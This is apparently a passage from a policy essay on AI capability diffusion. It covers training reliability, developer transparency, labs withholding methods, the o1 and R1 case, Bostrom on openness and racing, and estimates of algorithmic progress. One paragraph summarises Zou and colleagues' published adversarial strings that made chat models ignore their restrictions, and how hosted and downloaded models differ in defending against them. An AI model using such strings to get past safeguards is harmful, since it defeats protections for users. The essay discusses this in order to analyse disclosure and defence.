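Those faults are constant at this scale. In 2022, Meta published an unusually candid logbook from the training of OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size that it trained on 992 chips. Over about two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. The loss also rose out of control several times, so the team went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with a lower learning rate. At the best speed Meta reported for its chips, the arithmetic alone would have taken two to three weeks.

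This work has become more routine since then. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, roughly one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and the chips still spent over 90% of the time on useful training. DeepSeek reported never having to return to an earlier copy of V3. Both companies had experienced teams by then, so a newcomer's results would probably fall between these and the ones in the OPT logbook.

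### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

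The fall is partly due to changes in the index, whose compilers rewrote many questions, made some harder and added new companies. But some companies also withdrew information. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture.

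The total score is a poor guide to containment. Only 34 of the 100 questions concern the resources used to build a model, and the rest cover topics such as its risks, distribution and effects on society. DeepSeek scored just 32, yet its V3 report gives would-be builders the equations, settings and cluster layout.

The index also shows that a company can release a model's weights without being open about its training. Alibaba, which releases weights, scored 26. Chinese companies that release weights usually keep the training data, data-preparation programs and training code private, ChinaTalk (2026) reports. American companies do much the same. OpenAI disclosed the GPU-hours for its open-weight model gpt-oss, but the table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* leaves the number of training tokens blank. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found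 that none came with the full data recipe. People who download such a model cannot repeat its training or see why it worked.

A few projects do release everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, publishes the weights of its OLMo models together with the training text, the code and copies of the model saved during training. A public consortium in Switzerland did the same with Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. These releases fill many of the gaps. A newcomer can see which documents OLMo's developers discarded, run the same filter and compare the results at each stage.

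Apertus gives some idea of what a complete public recipe can achieve. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 15 trillion training tokens and 6 million GPU-hours for it. By the 6ND rule, its training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3's. Its developers nevertheless claimed results near the best only among fully open models, and nobody considered it a frontier model. The comparison is rough because Apertus uses all its parameters for every token, which is less efficient, and its developers excluded text whose owners had objected, which most companies probably would not do. Still, it suggests that a large amount of compute and an honest description of one way to use it are not enough to produce the best model possible with that compute.

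### What a newcomer can buy or relearn

Most of the missing know-how can be relearned. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, and by the end of 2024 it had a model that, in its own tests, performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It learned what it could from public papers and rediscovered or invented the rest, but it also had a hedge fund's backing and thousands of chips for experiments. People learn which settings work at scale by running experiments, so a group that is short of chips will learn slowly, however good its engineers are. Hiring people who have already done the work lets a group skip some of those experiments.

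Money can buy much of what a developer needs beyond the equations. Text is available free or under licence, specialist companies sell reinforcement-learning tasks, and renting eight H100s for two hours costs $48. Many companies and most governments could afford a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, but they would also need to find the staff and be allowed to rent the chips.

The scarce ingredient at the frontier is chips in very large numbers. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch, put the largest Chinese training runs at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as of October 2026. That is six times DeepSeek-V3's compute, but a twenty-fifth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch had estimated for a single run a year before. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

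Other data is scarce because nobody sells it. A company with hundreds of millions of users can see what people ask for and where its models fail. It also has records of its failed experiments, which hardly anyone publishes, so its researchers know what not to try again.

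## Does keeping new methods unpublished slow their spread?

Nobody can make the transformer secret again, but developers can choose not to publish new methods. The leading American companies now withhold most commercially valuable ones. Whether this keeps a method from rivals depends on how hard it is to rediscover. Reasoning models are an unusually good case for estimating how long such a secret lasts.

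### How the leading laboratories stopped publishing

Machine-learning researchers publish by default. According to Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews, they do so because a paper at a major conference brings them status and helps them win jobs and promotion. Once the paper is out, they can demand a citation but cannot stop anyone from using the idea.

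OpenAI stopped publishing its methods in stages. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates the secrecy about training procedures to GPT-3, which seems too early. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights in 2020, but it published the number of layers, the width and the mixture of training data. The 2023 GPT-4 report gave none of these details and confirmed little beyond the use of a transformer and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share so much in its early years. He said that competition was, at the time, a bigger reason than safety for withholding details.

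Google DeepMind seems to have tightened its rules later. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times cited seven current and former scientists at the laboratory when it reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of papers. An excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One of them told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

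Until 2025, Meta was the exception among large American AI companies in publishing its methods. It described Llama 3 in a paper of about ninety pages, but released Llama 4 without a technical report. Wan and colleagues found that Meta's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell by 29 points in a year, to roughly half its previous level.

Detailed accounts of methods near the frontier now come mostly from China. Like DeepSeek, the companies behind Kimi (Moonshot AI) and GLM (Zhipu) published long technical reports in 2026. Alibaba may now be publishing less than before. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, searched until the end of August 2026 for models with a technical report, and the newest Alibaba model in their sample is Qwen 3, from May 2025. They didn't try to list every model, so this is only weak evidence.

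Islam and Zaman scored 41 releases on 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text. DeepSeek's first three entries each scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3, the last being V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model. Qwen 3 scored 5. As with the broader transparency index, these low scores reveal little about methods, because 15 of the criteria concern data and only three concern methods. The audit also gave no credit for an earlier description unless the newer documents stated that it still applied, so a lower score doesn't prove that a company decided to hide something.

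### The case of o1 and R1

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The company reported that the full o1 model solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o.

OpenAI published only part of its method. It announced that the model had learned to use its intermediate steps through large-scale reinforcement learning, and included charts showing that accuracy rose with both the amount of this training and the time the model spent on a question. It left out the algorithm, the training problems and how it scored answers. OpenAI also showed users a summary instead of the model's actual steps, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

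DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview was released. It published R1's weights and method on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. By DeepSeek's measurements, R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems and the December version of o1 solved 79.2%.

The most informative result in DeepSeek's paper concerns a trial model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with the pretrained V3 model and, without showing it any sample solutions, trained it by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, its answers grew longer, and it began to go back over its own steps and correct them without being shown how. DeepSeek also reported two methods that had failed: scoring each intermediate step with a second model, and searching systematically through many possible next steps. Many outsiders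 had guessed that o1 relied on one of these, so reporting the failures saved other groups some work.

The parts of the method were already in the literature. Google researchers had shown in January 2022 that models solve more problems when a prompt leads them to write out their steps. That March, a paper from Stanford and Google described training a model on whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement-learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, and the Allen Institute for AI described training on automatically checked answers in November 2024. DeepSeek then showed publicly that these simple ingredients, applied to a strong model at sufficient scale, gave gains like o1's. Moonshot AI reported similar results for its Kimi k1.5 model in the same week, also without step scores or search. Since two companies published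 the same idea within days of each other, it was probably within reach of any well-equipped team that thought it worth trying.

R1 is a better test of secrecy than GPT-4 because DeepSeek already had the chips and a good model, and mostly lacked knowledge. Rivals needed about a year to match GPT-4, but they also had to assemble chips and data in that time, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from the missing details. R1 needed little extra compute. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek put the additional training at about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, which is about 5% of what V3 had taken.

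How much of R1 DeepSeek developed independently remains in dispute. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on having independently found "some of the core ideas" behind o1, but OpenAI has never published the method, so outsiders cannot tell what the other ideas were. OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web text used to train V3 probably contained some. Because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning steps, outputs collected from o1 could have supplied only part of what R1 learned. Within days of DeepSeek's paper, a group at Berkeley reproduced the self-checking behaviour in a small model trained on a number puzzle, for less than $30, although their starting model, made by Alibaba, may already have been trained on reasoning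 text. The result supports DeepSeek's account of why its method works, but it doesn't settle where all of R1's training data came from.

The length of the delay is also uncertain. OpenAI's secret lasted about four months after the product's release. But Reuters had reported in November 2023 on a mathematical reasoning project at OpenAI called Q*, and later press reports connected it with o1. If those reports were right, OpenAI had at least the beginnings of the method 14 months before DeepSeek published. I guess the announcement ended much of the protection, because rivals learned from it that reinforcement learning on reasoning steps was worth a large investment, and a company can't hide that if it wants to sell the model.

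### How methods leave a company

Besides discovering a method independently, rivals can learn from a product's behaviour. OpenAI billed customers for o1's hidden reasoning, for instance, so they could tell how long it was even though they couldn't read it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues worked out the width of two older OpenAI models from their responses for under $20. This was worth little to a competitor, because a model's exact shape has little effect on its loss. OpenAI changed its service afterwards. A model's training recipe is much harder to infer from its answers than its width.

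Researchers who change jobs take far more knowledge with them than papers reveal. By the end of 2023, all eight people who wrote the transformer paper had left Google, several of them to found AI companies, and former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021. Californian law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. An engineer who changes jobs there cannot legally take documents but will remember which experiments failed. British law restricts employees more, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some staff in Britain to non-compete terms of up to a year. Such terms would delay the spread of what they know for longer than the embargo on papers does.

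Unpublished methods can also spread through theft, which can lead to prosecution. American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, in March 2024. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the systems that make thousands of them work together, while building a technology company in China. The files covered the engineering behind large training runs, which papers describe least well and which published equations could not replace. The verdict came more than three years after the thefts began. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone in China had used the files, so the case is poor evidence of how much capability spreads through theft.

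Trade-secret law does not protect against a rival who finds the same method independently. OpenAI could complain about distillation, but it had no claim to the idea of rewarding a model for right answers.

### Bostrom on openness and racing

Whether slower spread is desirable is a separate question. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, was the first to examine it thoroughly, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness to speed up AI research somewhat but thought its effect on competition mattered more.

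If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in compute and data, so more of them will be close to the leader. Suppose the leader has a working system and needs six more months to make it safe. It can take that time if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, a less careful developer would overtake it. The more competitors there are, the likelier it is that one of them will go ahead without safeguards. Similarly, only a developer with a comfortable lead can adopt a safety measure that makes its system run slower and still stay ahead.

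Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. It makes competition closer, so one company or a small group is less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. It also lets outsiders help with safety, where he thought they would be especially useful because developers deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities. The effect on the distribution of power is harder to predict. Public algorithms favour governments and rich companies if compute is the bottleneck, but they favour a small group if the bottleneck is one last idea that the group can add to published work.

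His verdict was tentative and depended on what was shared. He thought openness about safety techniques was good as long as it didn't reveal too much else. For algorithms and code, he thought timing was important. A method published many years before AI becomes dangerous would have spread by then anyway, so a developer might start open and close later. But he noted that a developer who can close at any time has not credibly promised to share anything. For example, OpenAI's founders had presented openness as a protection against concentrated power, but the company later became less open.

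Bostrom's argument about racing assumes that secrecy gives the leader a useful lead. The R1 case suggests that the lead lasts months when rivals have reason to look for the method. A four-month lead would cover most, but not all, of the six months of safety work that Bostrom discusses.

### When publication helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent the misuse. Researchers had been relying on the example of computer security, where disclosing a flaw in a program usually leads the program's maker to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers cannot assume disclosure will lead to similar fixes in their field.

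How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It therefore most helps people who could apply a method but could not have discovered it. How much publication helps defenders depends on whether it brings more people to work on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how easily that defence reaches everyone who needs it. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but countering convincing fake text may require millions of readers to change their habits.

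A more efficient training method meets these conditions poorly. No fix can make training expensive again. Publication gives strong rivals little, since they may find the method within months anyway, but it gives a lot to groups like the one at Berkeley, and a few such groups may have bad intentions. Defenders also get cheaper models, but nothing aimed at a particular threat. Considering misuse alone, there is a reasonable case for delaying publication. However, the conditions leave out the ordinary benefits of cheaper AI, which may be much larger.

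The effect of publishing an attack technique depends heavily on where the model runs. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published a way to generate strings of characters that made chat models ignore their restrictions. A company that hosts its model can block the published strings at once, but people who have downloaded a model can keep using an unprotected copy. Even for hosted models the repair was partial, because researchers kept finding new strings. Warning the affected companies before publishing, as Zou and colleagues did, lets them start on defenses earlier and still informs everyone else of the weakness.

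Developers have to learn a safety method before it can help, which favors publishing it. Some methods, such as better ways to notice that a model is misbehaving, offer attackers little, but others also make models more capable. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used a training procedure to convey goals that people cannot write down as a formula, which they saw as a safety problem. Five years later, the same procedure turned GPT-3 into an assistant that people wanted to use. A paper that teaches developers to make models follow instructions also helps them build a better product, so it should be judged partly as a paper on training methods.

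### What secrecy costs and what delay is worth

Secrecy can hide embarrassing results as easily as valuable ones. According to the Financial Times report cited in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Users of those models had an interest in knowing. Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing an account of its safety testing, and a six-page one followed three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). But a company can publish test results and still keep its training method secret.

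Companies may also keep whole models to themselves. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers gave a clear answer on whether laboratories would release models capable of AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep the models internal, and a fifth expected public release. Those who expected internal use tended to worry more about the loss of outside scrutiny. Others gave reasons why the models might not stay internal, such as leaks by insiders and the money to be made from selling access.

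The damage to safety research is harder to avoid, because outside researchers need to study models that resemble the most capable ones. OpenAI showed only summaries of o1's reasoning steps, so outsiders could not examine whether the steps reflected how the model reached its answers. After DeepSeek released R1, outsiders could read every step and run experiments on the model. Secrecy slows ordinary research too, as Iris.ai's chief executive complained in The Next Web's article. It also concentrates power in the companies that hold the methods, at least until others catch up.

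Supporters of secrecy can accept all this and still argue that even a few months' delay is useful if developers use the time to test a model or prepare defences. But the delays don't accumulate. If a company hides ten successive methods and rivals find each one four months later, the company stays only about four months ahead.

Secrecy delays weaker groups only until someone publishes the method. After DeepSeek published its paper, OpenAI's method was no longer secret from any university or start-up. Lasting secrecy would require everyone who finds a method to withhold it, including competitors in China who gain users and reputation by publishing. Some proposals for an international halt to dangerous AI development would attempt this. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) include protecting "algorithmic secrets" among the measures,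 but note that it would still take significant effort to put into practice.

### Could AI systems rediscover methods cheaply?

These delays reflect how fast human researchers work, and relatively few people can advance the frontier. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that limits on those people would become far less effective if AI systems could do the research. A company without experienced staff might then rediscover an unpublished method by paying for enough computing time.

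Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2026 that their models were doing a growing part of their research. Each company measured its own projects, and each benefits from appearing to be ahead. The figures also come from laboratories that already have the chips, the code and the records of earlier experiments, so they are little help in judging what a newcomer could do with the same models.

*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tested rediscovery more directly. The experimenters made strong open-weight models forget well-known algorithms, 20 in all, and asked the models to reinvent them. They had only limited success. Preventing a model from writing an algorithm's name, without making it forget anything, also lowered its success considerably, which suggests that it had been relying on memory. But hints closed much of the gap. This matters for trade secrets because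 a product announcement is a kind of hint, and OpenAI's announcement of o1 was a good one.

More capable models than the ones in this test exist, and they may do better. But a textbook algorithm is quick to check on one computer, while a new training method may need thousands of GPU-hours before anyone can tell whether it works. AI systems could propose hundreds of candidates in a day, but somebody would still need the chips to try them. Tests of rediscovery also tend to supply the question. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) tested whether teams of six AI agents could rediscover the findings of published conference papers, and gave them each paper's research question and experimental set-up. A company looking for a rival's secret method has to work out what to investigate.

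## Do better methods remove the need for large amounts of compute?

Better methods reduce the amount of compute that the next developer needs. If that amount fell far enough, governments would gain nothing by controlling chips, because a computer that anyone can buy would be enough. The debate about containment therefore depends heavily on how fast the compute requirement is falling, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of twenty.

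### How researchers measure progress in methods

Researchers express algorithmic progress as the ratio of the compute an old method needs to the compute a new one needs for the same capability. If an old method takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some test score and a new one takes 2 × 10²³, the gain is fivefold. At a rate of 3× a year, the same score takes a third of the compute after one year and a ninth after two. Most studies also count gains from better training data, so the progress they measure isn't strictly algorithmic.

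In an early study from 2020, Hernandez and Brown compared 15 image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend on the score chosen. Progress looks faster with a harder score, because an early model could have reached an easy score with a little more compute but might have needed far more to reach a hard one.

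Language models are harder to measure. Many companies no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Tests also wear out, often within months, and once all the new models score close to 100% a test cannot tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with worn-out tests by joining 38 of them into one scale. They gave every model a capability C and every test a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

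score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit better scores 88%. They then looked for the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its highest setting, 2.65.

### Why the estimates run from 3× to 60×

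The most cited estimate is that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance by about 3× a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a scaling law to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. In this law, better methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more training text. For example, if a year's progress made every parameter and every token count as 1.7, the gain in compute would be 1.7 × 1.7, or about 2.9. The compute needed halved about every eight months, which is 2.8× a year.

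"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a given level of performance to halve, and the estimate is more uncertain than most people who quote it realise. The paper first gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to efficiency gains of 1.8× to 5.3× a year. The conference version gives a wider interval at only 90% confidence, 2 to 22 months, or about 1.5× to 64× a year.

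Ho, Denain and colleagues arrived at about 6× with their combined scale, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which collects such estimates, gives the range as 2× to 50×. Their main method assumes a straight line between capability and the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k log₁₀F + b

Here k is the capability that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. When b rises, the same capability takes less compute, but the estimated reduction is very sensitive to k. Suppose that a year's progress raises b by 0.4 (a figure chosen for the arithmetic). If tenfold compute adds 0.5 units of capability, the reduction is 10^(0.4/0.5), or 6.3×. If it adds only 0.3 units, the reduction is about 22×. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from just 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families. Two other methods in their paper gave 10× and 20×.

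*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports the highest figures. For each level on an index of ten tests compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, Scher listed the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. He did not use a model of how compute and capability are related. The median slope was a 16× reduction in compute per year. A weighted average was 57×, which he rounded to 60×.

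| Estimate | What it compares | Rate per year | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Prediction of text by models from 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability on a scale made from 38 tests | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | The cheapest model yet at each score, 2023 to 2025 | 16× or 60× | 2× to 30,000× at single scores |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher set out to measure catch-up progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls for later developers. Unlike the pioneer, they know the capability is achievable and can train on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of a larger one's capability for 3% of its training compute. The usual accounting records this as a gain of more than thirtyfold because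 it leaves out the larger model's training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models where they could identify them. Scher kept them, reasoning that future developers will naturally use the models that exist.

I think Scher asked the better question for containment, because a group that wants a dangerous capability will take any help it can get. But his rate includes gains from using a stronger model's outputs, which a group can't get from published equations. A group without access to those outputs should expect slower progress than his rate implies.

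The estimates also cover different periods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' data end in 2023, before reasoning models. Epoch AI lists one estimate that early reasoning models improved results on some tests as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have. A single jump that large produces a very high annual rate if the data cover only two years. Reasoning models also write much longer answers, so they need less training compute partly because they use more compute each time someone runs them. Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one beat the older with about a tenth of the training compute, but cost more to run.

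Noise also affects these estimates, especially the 60× figure. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach a score of 45, and it used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less. The field's methods as a whole had not improved in that week, but Scher's line for this level falls by a factor of 30,000 a year. Removing this level from his weighted average lowers it from 57× to about 25×. When a critic objected to particular models, Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 and recalculated. The average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, so the median is more trustworthy.

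The critic also suspected that newer models do well partly because developers train for the tests. He still thought 3× was too low an estimate of catch-up progress. His forecast for the following year was closer to Scher's than their argument suggests. He expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold, and Scher expected it to fall 20-fold.

Low estimates have problems too. Epoch AI's article, whose writer also worked on the 3× estimate, acknowledges that the estimate assumed equally good methods at every laboratory in a given year. Correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. His own guess for all of training is now 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

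The agreement among estimates of "about 3×" or "about 4×" is weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three of them: the eight-month halving time, a guess of 4× by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a calculation of 3× from the prices that companies charge for using models. Only the first is a measurement of training compute.

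### GPT-4 on a single chip

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second completes about 10²¹ in a month, so one chip would have needed 20,000 months, or nearly 1,700 years, to train GPT-4 with the methods of the time. Better methods shorten this. If they reduce the compute needed by a factor of r each year, one chip could do the training in a month after log(20,000)/log(r) years.

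| Rate per year | Years needed | Date, counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9.0 | March 2032 |
| 6× | 5.5 | September 2028 |
| 16× | 3.6 | October 2026 |
| 60× | 2.4 | August 2025 |

GPT-4 scored 21.5 on Scher's index, and the closest level he tracked is 20. In his data, the compute needed to reach that level fell by 8.6× a year between March 2023 and July 2025, or by a factor of about 150 over the whole period. This leaves roughly 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or eleven years on one chip. If the 60× rate had applied to GPT-4, somebody with one chip could have matched it in the summer of 2025.

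That is still a large fall, to less than half the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. But it is about a hundred times the compute that the 60× rate predicts for the same date. The comparison also favours the newer models, because the index includes tasks such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in early 2023. Scher's data end in September 2025, and later models may have come closer. At 8.6× a year, one chip would be enough in the autumn of 2027.

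The prediction failed because 60× a year is an average across capability levels, some of which he could follow for only seven months, and GPT-4's level happened to improve more slowly. Compounded over 2.4 years, the difference between 60× and 8.6× a year grows to a factor of about 100. Anyone who extrapolates one of these rates for five or ten years should expect errors at least that large, in either direction.

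So small a training run may also limit what the model can learn. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10²¹ FLOP trains a model of about 3 billion parameters on 58 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of 2.33 for this model, compared with 2.00 for GPT-3. Better data and methods would have to close that gap and then the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but a rate of improvement measured on runs a hundred times larger is poor evidence that it will happen on schedule.

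Barnett, in *The Closing Window*, thinks governance based on compute would probably become infeasible if, for example, one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Whether better methods could ever make one chip enough depends on where the past gains came from.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

At the rate Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If this gain came from a long series of separate inventions, removing them from a modern model one at a time should increase the compute it needs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a set of these tests, called ablation experiments, run at MIT on small transformers.

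Gundlach and colleagues changed how the model represents word order, the function inside the feed-forward step, the rescaling of vectors, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. They then compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Based on the separate gains multiplied together, the transformer should have needed 21.7 times less compute, but it needed only 7.9 times less because the improvements overlap.

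They had not tested mixture of experts, better data or better ways of cutting text into tokens. Including estimates for these from other papers (2×, 3× and 1.6×) brought the total to about 76×. The 22,000 figure is still nearly 300 times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by training models of several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. They also compared a modern transformer with one that lacked four of the main changes made since 2017, and the modern transformer's advantage stayed about the same at every size.

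They identified one other gain that grows with scale, the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice about model size to the Chinchilla rule. The two rules recommend similar models when compute is small and increasingly different ones as it grows, so a developer with little compute lost little by following Kaplan's advice.

The researchers extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. This gave efficiency gains of 352× for the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7× for the Chinchilla rule and 2.6× for everything else, or about 3,360× in total. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, transformers and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total, and the gains from both depend on the amount of compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, eleven years of better methods gave a gain of perhaps 20×, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

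Publishing a new method can widen the gap between large and small developers if the method saves a greater share of compute in larger runs. As an invented example, suppose a method halves the compute needed for a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP, a gain of 2×, and the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in the size of the run. A company that trains with 10²⁵ FLOP gets a gain of 256×, while a group with one chip for a month (about 10²¹ FLOP) gets 16×. The 2017 transformer seems to have worked like this, so its publication helped large companies most.

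Many of the later refinements, by contrast, help small and large developers by the same modest factor. A small group that starts today already has the transformer, so it cannot gain again from adopting it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if transformers with mixture of experts keep growing in size, their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2× relative to an ordinary transformer. A rate measured from a 2012 starting point is therefore no guarantee of similar gains for people who already use today's methods.

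The extrapolation is uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and the figure of 352 depends heavily on the exact slope of the LSTM line. Little published advice exists on training large LSTMs, so a better-tuned one might do better. Even if the figures are right, a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

The writer at Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the remaining efficiency gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, methods would have become a million times more efficient in that time, and changes in architecture seem unlikely to account for that. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to text that they filtered carefully or generated with other models. He adds that models improved a good deal over the past year without much growth in training compute,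 which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, so their result does not show whether small developers benefit less from better data. Anyone can download a good data set that a company gives away, as Karpathy did for nanochat. The conclusion that published methods favour the rich is therefore fairly strong for architecture, but it may not hold for data and distillation. These are also the most likely explanation for Scher's high rates.

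### Who gains when methods improve

Followers do not necessarily catch up when a new method reduces everyone's compute needs by the same factor. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that each actor, including the leader, can reach a higher level with the same resources.

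Suppose the leader has 10²⁶ FLOP, a follower has 10²⁴, and a new method makes both ten times more efficient. The follower can now train a model that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP, and the leader can train one that would have taken 10²⁷. The follower is closer to the old frontier, but the leader has passed it and still has a hundred times as much compute.

If neither budget grows, the follower's delay in reaching any given capability is the logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets, divided by the logarithm of the annual rate of progress. If the leader's budget is 100 times the follower's, the delay is 4.2 years when progress is 3× a year, two years at 10× and 1.1 years at 60×. Distillation shortens the delay, but it gets longer if the gains depend on scale, because the follower then benefits less than the leader from every new method.

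Cheaper chips add to the access effect. In a 2025 study of the compute behind new methods, Barnett puts the improvement in performance per dollar at about 1.3× a year. Together with a 3× yearly gain from better methods, this cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year, or about 900 over five years, which is close to the thousandfold fall that Kembery cites. If methods improve by 10× a year instead, the cost falls a hundredfold in less than two years.

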